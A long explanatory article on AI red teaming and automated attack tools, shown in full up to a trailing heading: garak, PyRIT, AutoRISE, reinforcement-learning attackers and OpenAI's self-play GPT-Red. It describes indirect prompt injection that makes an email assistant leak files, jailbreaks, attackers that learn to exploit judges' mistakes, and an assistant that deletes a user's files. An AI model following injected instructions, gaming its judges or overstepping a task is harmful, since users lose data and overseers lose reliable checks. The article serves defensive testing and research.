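# Automated red-teaming tools for AI systems, and the case for withholding them

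## Red teaming and what counts as a security gap in an AI system

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses that the owner can fix. Armies, banks and companies that develop artificial intelligence all do it. In AI, the target is usually a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text) or a product that contains one. The attackers may be employees, outside specialists or members of the public. Programs can also now run much of the search by themselves, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has built one that it keeps in-house.

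*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites histories that trace the roots of red teaming to warfare and religious practice hundreds of years ago. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" to represent its own side. Computer security borrowed the term, and AI developers borrowed it from computer security.

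Red teaming entered US policy on AI in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws included discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The definition is very broad, since testing under it need not involve an attack. Most definitions in security centre on imitating an attacker, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*. The order lasted only 15 months, according to the Longterm Wiki, but people continued to use the term loosely after the order ended.

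Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises from that period, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a mix of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises had little in common. Some organisations ran one round of attacks, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Some recruited experts in law or national security, some used crowd workers, and some used language models as the attackers. The choice of attacker affected the findings. Crowd workers short of time kept returning to topics where harmful output was easy to produce, and may have left harder ones untouched. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the bad behaviour. Feffer and colleagues accept red teaming as a "big-tent idea" but think that offering it as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater".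 The complaint is fair, because knowing that a system was red-teamed means little without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind and what they counted as a success.

### An office assistant reads a booby-trapped email

Suppose an office manager, Mara, has an AI assistant that can read her inbox, draft replies and send mail. A stranger emails her about printer paper. Below the signature, the stranger has added instructions in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the message to send back a copy of the office holiday calendar. When Mara asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant writes it and also sends the stranger the calendar.

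A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner or user forbids. Here it is the assistant's tendency to act on commands in Mara's mail. An *exploit* is a concrete input or procedure that uses the vulnerability, in this case the stranger's email. One vulnerability can have many exploits, since the stranger could have worded the commands in many ways.

A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. This stranger can send Mara mail but cannot read her inbox or change the assistant's settings, and wants the calendar. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. If the bank fears cat burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the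 door, it gives the team personnel files. Lockpicks would not help the smooth talker and might expose them.

Red-teaming software has a built-in threat model. CSET surveyed 23 such tools and related resources and found that the inputs a tool handles, its data and its degree of automation limit the attackers it can imitate. A tool that plants hidden instructions to make an office assistant leak files does not fully represent the risk that the same assistant will wreck the company's servers with no attacker involved. A company that gets a clean result from that tool has learned something about how its assistant handles emails from strangers, but very little about other risks.

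The stranger attacked Mara with a *prompt injection*, which is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. A prompt injection is *indirect* when the attacker hides the text in a web page, email or file that the model reads, and *direct* when the attacker types it to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a direct example in which a visitor tells a car dealer's sales bot to forget its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas Mara is a user who was attacked and may never find out.

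### Who may give a model orders

Saying that an instruction has "no authority" assumes a ranking of instruction sources. OpenAI's ranking has four main levels, from highest to lowest: system messages from OpenAI, the developer who built the product, the user, and the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails the model has fetched. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer has told the model not to give answers away, and a student politely asks for just the answer. The model should offer a hint, because the developer outranks the student.

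Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the rule in mathematical form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that would satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. At each level,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

So each level narrows the choice that the levels above have left open. An instruction that would leave nothing to choose from drops out.

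Taken literally, though, the formula would not protect Mara. She asked for a summary and the stranger asked for the calendar, and the model can do both, so the instructions don't conflict unless someone with more authority has forbidden sending files to strangers. The *Model Spec* closes this gap with a stricter rule that tool outputs, attachments and quoted text have no authority by default. The model should therefore treat any command inside them as information about the email and not follow it.

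Even the stricter rule has an exception, because people delegate. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the notes in the project's files. If Mara says "do what Anna asks in her email", Anna's email gains some authority, and a request in it for the calendar is a legitimate instruction. Without Mara's permission, the same request could be an attack. OpenAI tells its models to ignore commands that clearly have nothing to do with the task, to follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and to ask when a command might be intended but could do serious damage, which leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking is "fundamentally unchanged".

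### How this differs from an ordinary software bug

The closest parallel in conventional software is SQL injection. A carelessly written program inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types database commands can run them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

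A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives Mara's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what should come next. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes the usual remedies as attempts to add the idea of an instruction to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" instructions from data. It suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. The stranger isn't allowed to send mail from Mara's account, but her assistant is, so the stranger gets the assistant to do it. No single line of code is at fault, because the tendency is spread across the numbers that training produced. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) locates the problem inside the model, which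 can give lower-ranking text more weight than the ranking allows.

The failure is also intermittent. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same email may work one time and fail the next. Suppose it works once in 50 tries on average, and each try is independent. A tester who sends it ten times has an 82% chance of missing the problem. An attacker who sends it to 200 offices has a 98% chance of at least one success. For this reason OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends running each test several times and reporting rates instead of a single pass or fail. Conventional programs also have intermittent faults, but an engineer who finds the cause of one can normally remove it.

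Repairing a model is also a matter of degree. As one option, developers can retrain it. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5-Mini on conversations in which a lower-ranking message tries to override a higher-ranking one. Its robustness against human attackers who adapted as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, a large improvement that still left it failing nearly one time in eight. The model got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, and its score for matching users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

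The other option is a safeguard outside the model. A filter could scan Mara's mail for suspicious instructions, but an attacker can swap in synonyms, encode the text or change its formatting, and OWASP recommends that testers try such variants. A limit in ordinary code is harder to get around. If the mail program sends nothing to an outside address until Mara clicks a button, the stranger's email can't get her calendar sent without her approval, however it is worded. The weakness in the model remains, and the stranger could still use it to spoil her summary. Such limits also make the assistant less useful by restricting what it can do. The Record, reporting on the NCSC's advice, quoted its view that prompt injection will "remain a residual risk" and mentioned one proposed fix whose author admitted it would "massively limit" what AI agents can do.

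### Four hard cases

A chatbot with some knowledge of law makes up a rule, and a user relies on it in court. CSET lists a case much like this as a vulnerability, and the 2023 order's wording would cover it. By the definition above it is only an error, because nobody made the chatbot do it. An attacker can't control when a random mistake happens or whom it affects, and that matters when the question is what a hostile person could do with an attack tool. The narrower definition can still look callous, since the user may be far worse off than Mara. If someone can produce the false answer on purpose, it does count as a vulnerability. In one of OpenAI's examples, a spam filter reads a comment whose writer has added a note assuring language models that the comment is not spam. If the note gets the comment past the filter, the writer has an exploit.

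Security gaps are harder to identify when a question could be innocent or malicious. For example, OpenAI wants its models to answer a shopkeeper who asks what shoplifting methods to look out for. It concedes that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, but regards that as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". A thief who gets the list this way has not exploited anything, because OpenAI allows the answer. If the same pose produces tips for getting away with theft, which OpenAI wants refused, it is a jailbreak. The distinction depends on the developer's policy, and policies can be unclear in borderline cases. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because no simple program could grade them objectively. Careful judges can disagree about whether a jailbreak worked, so any published success rate depends on the judge used.

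A stolen password to the server that runs Mara's assistant is a vulnerability, and possibly the worst on the list, since the thief may be able to read everything. But the model played no part in the theft, and retraining it would not help. Mara's employer needs to change the password and protect the new one better. If the assistant had instead followed a planted instruction to retrieve the password from an old message, the thief would have got in through a prompt injection, and changing the password would leave that route open.

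Finally, in an example from OpenAI, Mara asks the assistant to clean up her desktop, and it deletes all her files. The damage is worse than anything the stranger caused, but there is no attacker and no conflict over who is in charge. The assistant took an order from the right person and carried it out wrongly. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates the ability to satisfy a given instruction from the ability to work out which instruction prevails when sources disagree. Failures of the two can be difficult to tell apart from the outside, because a model that breaks a complicated rule may have obeyed an intruder or may just have lost track of the rule. Guo and colleagues therefore kept every task easy, so that a failure most likely meant the model had followed the wrong source. OpenAI's 2025 document listed misunderstanding a task and being misled by a third party under one heading; by Mowshowitz's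 account, the 2026 version gives third-party manipulation its own heading.

### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a way of scoring the replies. Garak, a tool from the chipmaker Nvidia, works roughly like this, and CSET uses it as the typical case. Benchmarks can run many tests at once and make it easy to compare models that have taken the same one. But they can't adapt their inputs to a model's replies. A red teamer who sees Mara's assistant ignore white text will try an attachment next, or spread the request over several messages. OWASP warns that a model which resists an attack in a single exchange may give way later in a long conversation. Results from each method can also be used in the other. For example, the team that ran one of the exercises on Claude published 38,961 attacks, which other developers can use to test their own models.

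Penetration testing is an older practice in which specialists try, again with permission, to break into an organisation's computers through weak passwords, badly configured servers and flaws in ordinary code. They would be well suited to finding the stolen-password problem but could easily miss the white text, because every program involved in that attack worked as its programmers intended. OWASP treats penetration testing and red teaming as separate kinds of test but recommends running them together, since the software that opens Mara's attachments can also have ordinary security flaws.

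In practice the labels overlap. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out eight phases, including reconnaissance, exploitation and persistence. These are penetration testing terms, but the manual applies them to safety and robustness as well as security. A company that follows it could report a leaked calendar and a made-up legal rule as findings of the same red-team exercise, although only the leak needed an attacker.

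## How an automated red-teaming tool works

An automated red-teaming tool is software that generates attacks on an AI system, runs them and scores the results, with little or no human work per attack. Suppose Mara's employer wants to test her email assistant before giving it to the whole office. An engineer sets up a copy of the assistant with an inbox of invented mail, and gives the tool the goal of making the assistant send the holiday calendar to an outside address. The tool writes an email with hidden instructions, delivers it, asks the assistant for a summary and checks the outbox. If the calendar hasn't been sent, the tool tries again with a different email, and it can repeat this for hours.

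The tool runs a loop: choose a goal, generate an attack, run it on the target, have a judge score the result, and use the score to choose the next attempt. The middle three steps are enough to find some flaws. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A second model flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, 18,444 in all, although the model writing the questions had only a one-line prompt and no information about the chatbot's weaknesses.

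### The five steps

A red-teaming tool can meet a vague goal too easily. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker model rewarded by a general content filter may end up eliciting only profanity, even though the filter also detects other harms. One remedy is a list of specific goals. For *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues compiled 510 harmful behaviours for tools to elicit, and tried to leave out requests that people often make for innocent reasons. Padmakumar and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, built a tool that accepts any goal written in ordinary English. A language model turns the goal into specific examples and a marking scheme. The tool never succeeded on some goals, because the examples had drifted so far from the original goal that the tool was attempting something different from what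 the judge checked for.

The attack can come from a file, from a program that disguises a stock request by translating or encoding it, or from a language model. A language model with safety training may refuse to write attacks. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by starting from a model without such training. Padmakumar and colleagues turned an ordinary safety-trained model into an effective attacker, so refusals do little to stop anyone who can retrain a model.

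The tool then runs the attack on a bare model or on a whole product. Mazeika and colleagues found that one setting, the maximum length of the target's reply, could change the measured success of an attack by up to 30%. Earlier researchers had not agreed on a length, so their published figures were not comparable.

For Mara's calendar, the judge can be a few lines of code that inspect the outbox. Most goals are harder to check, so a judge may search the reply for telltale words, or it may be a language model that grades the reply using a marking scheme. Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if the target clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if the code it writes doesn't run, because they want to measure the target's safeguards rather than its skill. An attack can therefore succeed by this standard without giving the attacker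 anything useful.

They define the attack success rate for a behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where x₁ to x_N are the attacks, f(xᵢ) is the target's reply to attack i, and c is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the reply and 0 if not. This is a share of attempts. Other researchers report the share of goals for which at least one of several attempts works, which can be much higher. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, gives both figures for an untrained attacker model. It succeeded in 4.3% of its attempts, but it achieved 23% of its goals within eight tries.

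Tools differ most in the last step, which is how they use the score. Some use it only in the final report, while others use it to redesign the whole attack.

### From fixed probes to rewritten strategies

Scanners are the simplest kind. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare their scanner, garak, to Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending out packets and analysing the responses. Garak sends prompts instead of packets. Each of its probes tests for one kind of weakness, such as a willingness to write malware or to recommend software packages that don't exist, and can send thousands of prompts in a run. A matching detector then checks the replies. Using a scanner takes little expertise. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, addresses developers who have just launched an office chatbot and don't yet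 know what a jailbreak is. But many of garak's probes follow a set plan. Derczynski and colleagues concede that this can make an audit "brittle" and leaves most possible inputs untried.

Frameworks let people script their own attacks from ready-made parts. They automate the repetitive work, but the user still has to plan the attack. Microsoft's red team has used its framework, PyRIT, in more than 100 operations, according to *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024). PyRIT's components connect to the target, supply prompts, disguise them, store conversations and score replies, and an "orchestrator" combines these components into an attack. A script can also reach the target indirectly, such as by sending it an email or planting text on a web page. In Promptfoo, another open-source framework, developers describe their application and the tests they want in a configuration file.

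A prompted attacker model takes over part of the planning. The user gives a language model a goal in words, and the model writes each message based on the target's previous reply. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this with PyRIT on Gandalf, a practice game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four levels. The attacker could use the whole conversation, while Gandalf answered each message without any record of the earlier ones.

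Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, whereas prompting leaves it unchanged. The attacker writes many attacks, the judge scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make it more likely to write attacks like those that scored well. Padmakumar and colleagues trained a small model this way, raising its attack success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar goals. GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps in-house, is also a trained attacker.

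In all these tools, people design the procedure for producing attacks. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) automates that design too. It gives a coding agent, an AI model that can write and run programs, a single file containing the entire attack procedure. The agent reads the results of the last round, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and edits the file. A separate program that the agent cannot change runs the new version for five minutes and scores it. If the score has gone up, the system keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the old file. The agent also keeps notes for later rounds.

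To test whether this freedom helped, Gautam and colleagues compared three versions of the agent over 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. A version that could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique, succeeded in 46% of attempts in the later rounds. A version that could also add new prompt templates reached 64%, and one that could rewrite anything in the file reached 79%. The gap could be larger or smaller on other models, since the comparison used only one target, which was no longer among the strongest. The two main runs, against six models in all, cost $116 and took about 15 hours. They produced two sets of 200 prompts, but the better set succeeded in only 8.5% of attempts on GPT-5.2, which the agent had not practised on.

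### Why trained attackers repeat one trick

Perez and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, and their attacker's success rate rose from 3.7% of questions to more than 40%. But 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker repeated one kind of question that worked, so a developer who reads the results learns about only one flaw.

The cause lies in how the training assigns credit. In Tava's experiment, which used a common form of reinforcement learning, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each goal. An attack earns a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each attack,

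Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward of the 16 and σ is their standard deviation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If four attacks succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the program makes the successes more likely and the failures less so. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the four successes are alike. If all 16 succeed with the same trick, every advantage is zero, and there is no pressure to try anything else.

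Small initial differences therefore grow. Attacks that resembled an earlier success at the same goal worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others. After 24 rounds, the attacker's output had lost nearly half its variety, and more than 80% of its attacks began with the same four words. When Tava also trained the target to learn from each attack, the attacks narrowed later but by about as much. Tava ran each condition only once, with 26 test goals, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is the same as in 2022.

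Perez and colleagues partly addressed the lack of variety by penalizing the attacker for straying too far from the original model. A heavier penalty preserved more variety but made the attacks succeed less often. Researchers at MIT later rewarded variety directly. According to MIT CSAIL, they gave their attacker extra reward for prompts whose words or meaning differed from those it had already tried, a method they call "curiosity-driven". They also had to reward natural-sounding language, because random nonsense is novel too and could get a high score from the judge by mistake. The attacker quickly found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a chatbot trained to avoid such replies.

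Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the problem in two. First, they had a language model write many varied goals, each with its own yes-or-no test. For a prompt injection, the goal might be to make the target urge the user to exercise, and the test would check whether the reply does so. The language model only has to supply variety, so it doesn't need to be able to achieve the goals itself. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve them.

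The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. Its reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length.

The first term is the judge's score. The second rewards the opening attempt for staying close to a sample attack for that goal. From the second attempt onwards, the third term replaces it and rewards difference from earlier attempts. The last term discourages padding, which is an easy way to make an attack look different. Because the terms multiply, an attack that works but nearly copies an earlier one gets almost no reward. If Beutel and colleagues had added the terms, a copy could still have earned most of the reward.

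To measure difference, the tool converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two attacks can follow the same template and still have different embeddings because they ask for different things. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compared the rest, which they call style. If φ(p) is an attack's embedding and P projects it onto the directions in which the goals vary, the style is φ(p) − φ(p)P. The reward for difference is 1 minus the similarity in style to the closest earlier attempt.

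The table gives the method's results for jailbreaks tested on GPT-4 Turbo. Success is the share of attempts whose output an automatic moderation filter flagged as unsafe. Higher variety scores mean the attacks differed more from one another.

| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, not trained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
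| Curiosity-driven method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt at a time in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Same, with a reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, with difference measured on style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The untrained attacker produced varied but ineffective attacks, and training it for success alone made them effective but repetitive. The new method's attacks succeeded somewhat less often but were much more varied. The comparison with the curiosity-driven method is weak because that method's success rate differed widely across its three training runs. On indirect prompt injection, an untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts, while versions rewarded for making their attacks different succeeded in 35% to 42%. These attacks pursued goals that the attacker had not trained on, and Beutel and colleagues hid them in a different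 kind of tool output.

The jailbreak results look worse when judged by each goal's own test. The attacker trained on one attempt at a time succeeded 15% of the time, and those rewarded for difference only 3%. They had mostly learned to get some unsafe text out of the target, whatever the assigned goal. Beutel and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which in the jailbreak experiment averaged the goal's test with the moderation filter, and the filter was easier to satisfy. Counting those attacks as coverage of several hundred different dangers would therefore be misleading.

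Later work suggests that rewarding variety helps, but that an attacker still does best by reusing whatever works. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists other methods that reward novelty, including Rainbow Teaming, which searches for the best attack of each type instead of the best attack overall. Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety and sometimes got a better attacker, but in other runs training collapsed and produced a very poor one. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that trained attackers can satisfy a reward for variety by rewording a few strategies. It rewards its own attacker for using strategies missing from a running catalogue of known ones. AutoRISE bases 60% of its score on success and the rest on four measures of variety and coverage. Even so, three of the nine techniques it started with produced 90% of its successes against the easier targets,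 and two that its agent devised produced 97% against the harder ones.

### How far repetition gets

A tool gains from repetition in the same way as an attacker who sends one email to 200 offices. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

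One reason real attempts are not independent is that goals differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on a tenth of the goals and no chance on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 tries on each goal the tool will have achieved about 10% of them, not the 63% that independence predicts. Tava's untrained attacker fits this pattern. At its success rate of 4.3% per attempt, independence predicts success on about 30% of goals within eight tries, or roughly eight of the 26, and the attacker achieved six. A gap of two goals could be luck, though uneven difficulty would also lower the number.

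If a target resists an idea, a hundred rewordings of it may add little to the first attempt. But an attacker that learns from feedback can improve as it goes. When Tava trained the attacker and the target together, the attacker's success rate against the original, untrained target rose from 4% to 84% of attempts in 24 rounds. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a test was, because ten thousand attempts may cover many ideas or only repeat one.

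The randomness in a model's replies also makes individual successful attacks hard to reproduce. When Gautam and colleagues replayed their attacks on two of the stronger models, the same prompt worked again only about 29% of the time on one and 43% on the other, though the overall success rates hardly changed between runs. A developer can therefore trust the tool's average success rates more than any single attack it lists.

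### When the judge is wrong

A tool makes 1,000 attempts, of which 10 truly succeed. The judge catches nine of these, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures, which is about 20. More than two thirds of the roughly 29 flaws the tool reports are therefore false, even though the judge was right about nearly 98% of the replies.

This problem arises because real successes are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 attempts had worked, the same judge would have flagged 180 real successes and 16 false ones, and 92% of its flags would have been correct. When researchers test a judge on sample replies, the share of correct flags therefore depends on how many of those replies are harmful. Gautam and colleagues compared their panel of three language models with human labels on 1,100 examples. At first only 66.5% of the panel's flags were correct, because its marking scheme confused discussing a harmful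 topic with helping someone do harm. A new scheme raised the figure to 91.3%. But their numbers imply that between a third and a half of the sample replies were harmful, while their first attacks on the hardest targets had a measured success rate of 1% to 2%. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate could produce that result even if every attack had failed.

Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. With the same 2% rate and a target that resists every attack, the chance of at least one false success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Many researchers count a goal as achieved if the judge flags any attempt, so a tool that makes enough attempts can appear to break a perfect defence.

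*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people checked 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed about 1,437 of them (22%). Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which relies on trying many random variations, had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. The title overstates the case a little, because the sample contained only replies that one judge had already flagged, and so left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But flagged replies are the ones that a tool puts in its report.

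An obvious remedy is to add more judges. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses three, with a fourth to break ties, but notes that judges can agree by chance. If two judges each flag 95% of replies at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is zero when judges agree only as often as expected by chance. Agreement beyond chance doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

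Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for whatever the judge flags, so the attacker may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the target's weaknesses. Padmakumar and colleagues saw this when they trained an early version of their attacker on a single garak detector, and Beutel and colleagues call it an open problem. Mazeika and colleagues recommend scoring the final results with a judge that wasn't used in training. They also recommend testing judges beforehand on difficult cases, such as random harmless paragraphs or replies that begin with a refusal and then comply.

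Perez and colleagues point out that missed successes are harder to deal with. A person can read 29 flagged replies in an afternoon and throw out the 20 false ones, but nobody is likely to look through the other 971 for the one the judge missed. A looser judge would miss fewer successes but flag more replies. Where the goal allows it, the best solution is a judge that checks a fact, such as whether the calendar left the outbox in Mara's case.

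### Where the category ends

A script that sends a fixed list of prompts and counts the failures is automated, but it doesn't generate attacks, so it is a benchmark. If a developer trains the target to resist every prompt on the list, the script will report no flaws, however many remain. Garak can be used as a benchmark or as a red-teaming tool. With only its fixed probes, it is a benchmark with a good library, but it can also paraphrase or encode its prompts, and one of its modules uses an attacker model that responds to the target's output.

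Suppose the engineer testing Mara's assistant asks a chatbot for 20 draft emails, sends the most promising one and reads the result. This is still human red teaming, with the chatbot's help, because every attack takes a person's time and judgement. PyRIT supports this way of working too. If the engineer connects the chatbot to the test inbox, adds a few lines of code to check the outbox and leaves it to run unattended, the same chatbot becomes the attacker model in an automated tool, although it is no better at writing attacks than before.

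AutoRISE is close to the fully automated end of the scale. Its standing instructions forbid the agent to ask for permission, since "the human may be away". But people still chose the targets and harm categories and wrote the scoring formula, and the agent was not allowed to edit any of these.

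## GPT-Red: an attacker model trained by self-play and kept inside OpenAI

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is a language model trained mainly to write prompt injections. OpenAI uses it to test new models before release and to supply attacks for *adversarial training*, in which a model learns to resist attacks by practising on them. Adversarial training needs far more attacks than people can write. The technical paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a target trained on a small collection of attacks learns to resist those but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red by *self-play*, in which an attacker model and defending models improve by competing with each other.

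### One round of training

Take an assistant like Mara's, whose task is to summarise the morning's mail. Wallace and colleagues call the model under attack the defender. A round of training goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and picks a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks one piece of untrusted content that the attacker may alter, such as the body of one email. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send a password to an outside server, and some background, such as the user's latest request.
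3. The attacker writes drafts and tries them on the defender. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one attack. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is legitimate, partly with ordinary code and partly with language models. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
5. The program puts the attack into the email, and the defender resumes its work from that point.
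6. The program scores both sides. The attacker wins if it achieves its goal. The defender wins if it resists the attack and finishes the summary.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models in the light of their scores.

Without the check in step 4, the attacker could win by changing things that no outsider controls, such as the format of the mail program's output. Scoring the summary prevents the defender from winning by refusing to open any email, which would keep it safe from the stranger but make it useless to Mara.

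The threat model gives GPT-Red information that a stranger emailing Mara would not have. After a trial run, GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the defender did, and often how probable each word of the reply was. This makes sense in training, where OpenAI wants the strongest attacker it can get, but it means that GPT-Red's success rates do not estimate what an outsider would achieve.

Wallace and colleagues tested self-play in smaller runs on the instruction conflicts in IH-Challenge. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current trick, then recovered as the attacker found another. They also tested saved versions of the attacker against defenders saved at other stages of training. Later attackers almost always did better against every version of the defender, so they hadn't forgotten their old tricks. Defenders trained by self-play improved faster and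 ended up more robust than defenders that faced an attacker that never learned.

### Letting the attacker rehearse

Human red teamers send an attack, see what happens and revise it. GPT-Red can do the same because it has a tool that runs a draft attack on the defender and returns the result, along with feedback from a judge.

To measure how much this helps, Wallace and colleagues took an internal model without the usual training to refuse and had it attack a GPT-5-series model in two ways. In one, it wrote separate attacks without seeing how any of them did. In the other, it made the same number of attempts in sequence and could learn from each. The sequential attacker succeeded at least once in a larger share of test cases, especially when it had many attempts. Since this model had no further training, the improvement came from access to the defender alone. Training adds to this improvement.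 GPT-Red used the tool more than GPT-5.5 did and succeeded more often for the same number of calls.

Some of what GPT-Red does with the tool looks more like programming than persuasion. In one exercise, the defender had to pick out the first European car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script to try several wordings five times each, found four that fooled the defender every time, and submitted one of them. In another, it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by gradually narrowing down the possibilities. Randomness in a model's replies made many of AutoRISE's successes hard to reproduce, but an attacker that tests each draft repeatedly can submit one that works reliably.

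### Many defenders at once

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Tava's attacker did the same, even against a target that learned from every attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including models that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. A trick that beats one defender may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it probes each one for its own weakness.

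To see whether the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. Some of the attacks failed there, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for query access, because some attacks would fail to transfer between any two different models, and the paper describes the single-defender runs only in words. Wallace and colleagues also judged the variety of the finished GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, whereas Beutel and colleagues had measured it.

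### Ordinary work as a source of attack scenarios

OpenAI already had many tasks for training its models to do useful work, such as searching the web, reading mail and calendars, and writing code. Wallace and colleagues turned these into attack scenarios by stopping the defender as it fetched outside content and letting the attacker rewrite part of that content, such as the text of a web page, a calendar entry or a file in a coding project. The attacker is not allowed to edit privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to a coding agent.

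In some scenarios the attacker has an image generator and must hide its instructions in a picture. GPT-Red produced a convincing coffee shop receipt with a malicious web address on it. If the picture replaces a document the defender needs, it must preserve the facts in the original so the defender can still do its job.

Reusing tasks gives OpenAI a great many scenarios that resemble the work its products do, each with an existing way to check whether the defender finished its task. When OpenAI adds a new kind of work to its models' training, it can turn that into attack scenarios too.

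The direct-injection and jailbreak scenarios don't fit this pattern. For direct injections, Wallace and colleagues expanded IH-Challenge, with rules that simple code can check, such as never revealing a PIN. For jailbreaks, a judge uses a marking scheme to compare the defender's reply with the most harmful answer possible. The researchers reject jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the reply gives the user no new information.

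OpenAI reports no comparison with an attacker trained only on purpose-built scenarios, so the evidence for converting tasks is indirect and comes from GPT-Red's results on systems unlike those it trained on.

### As much computing as a production model

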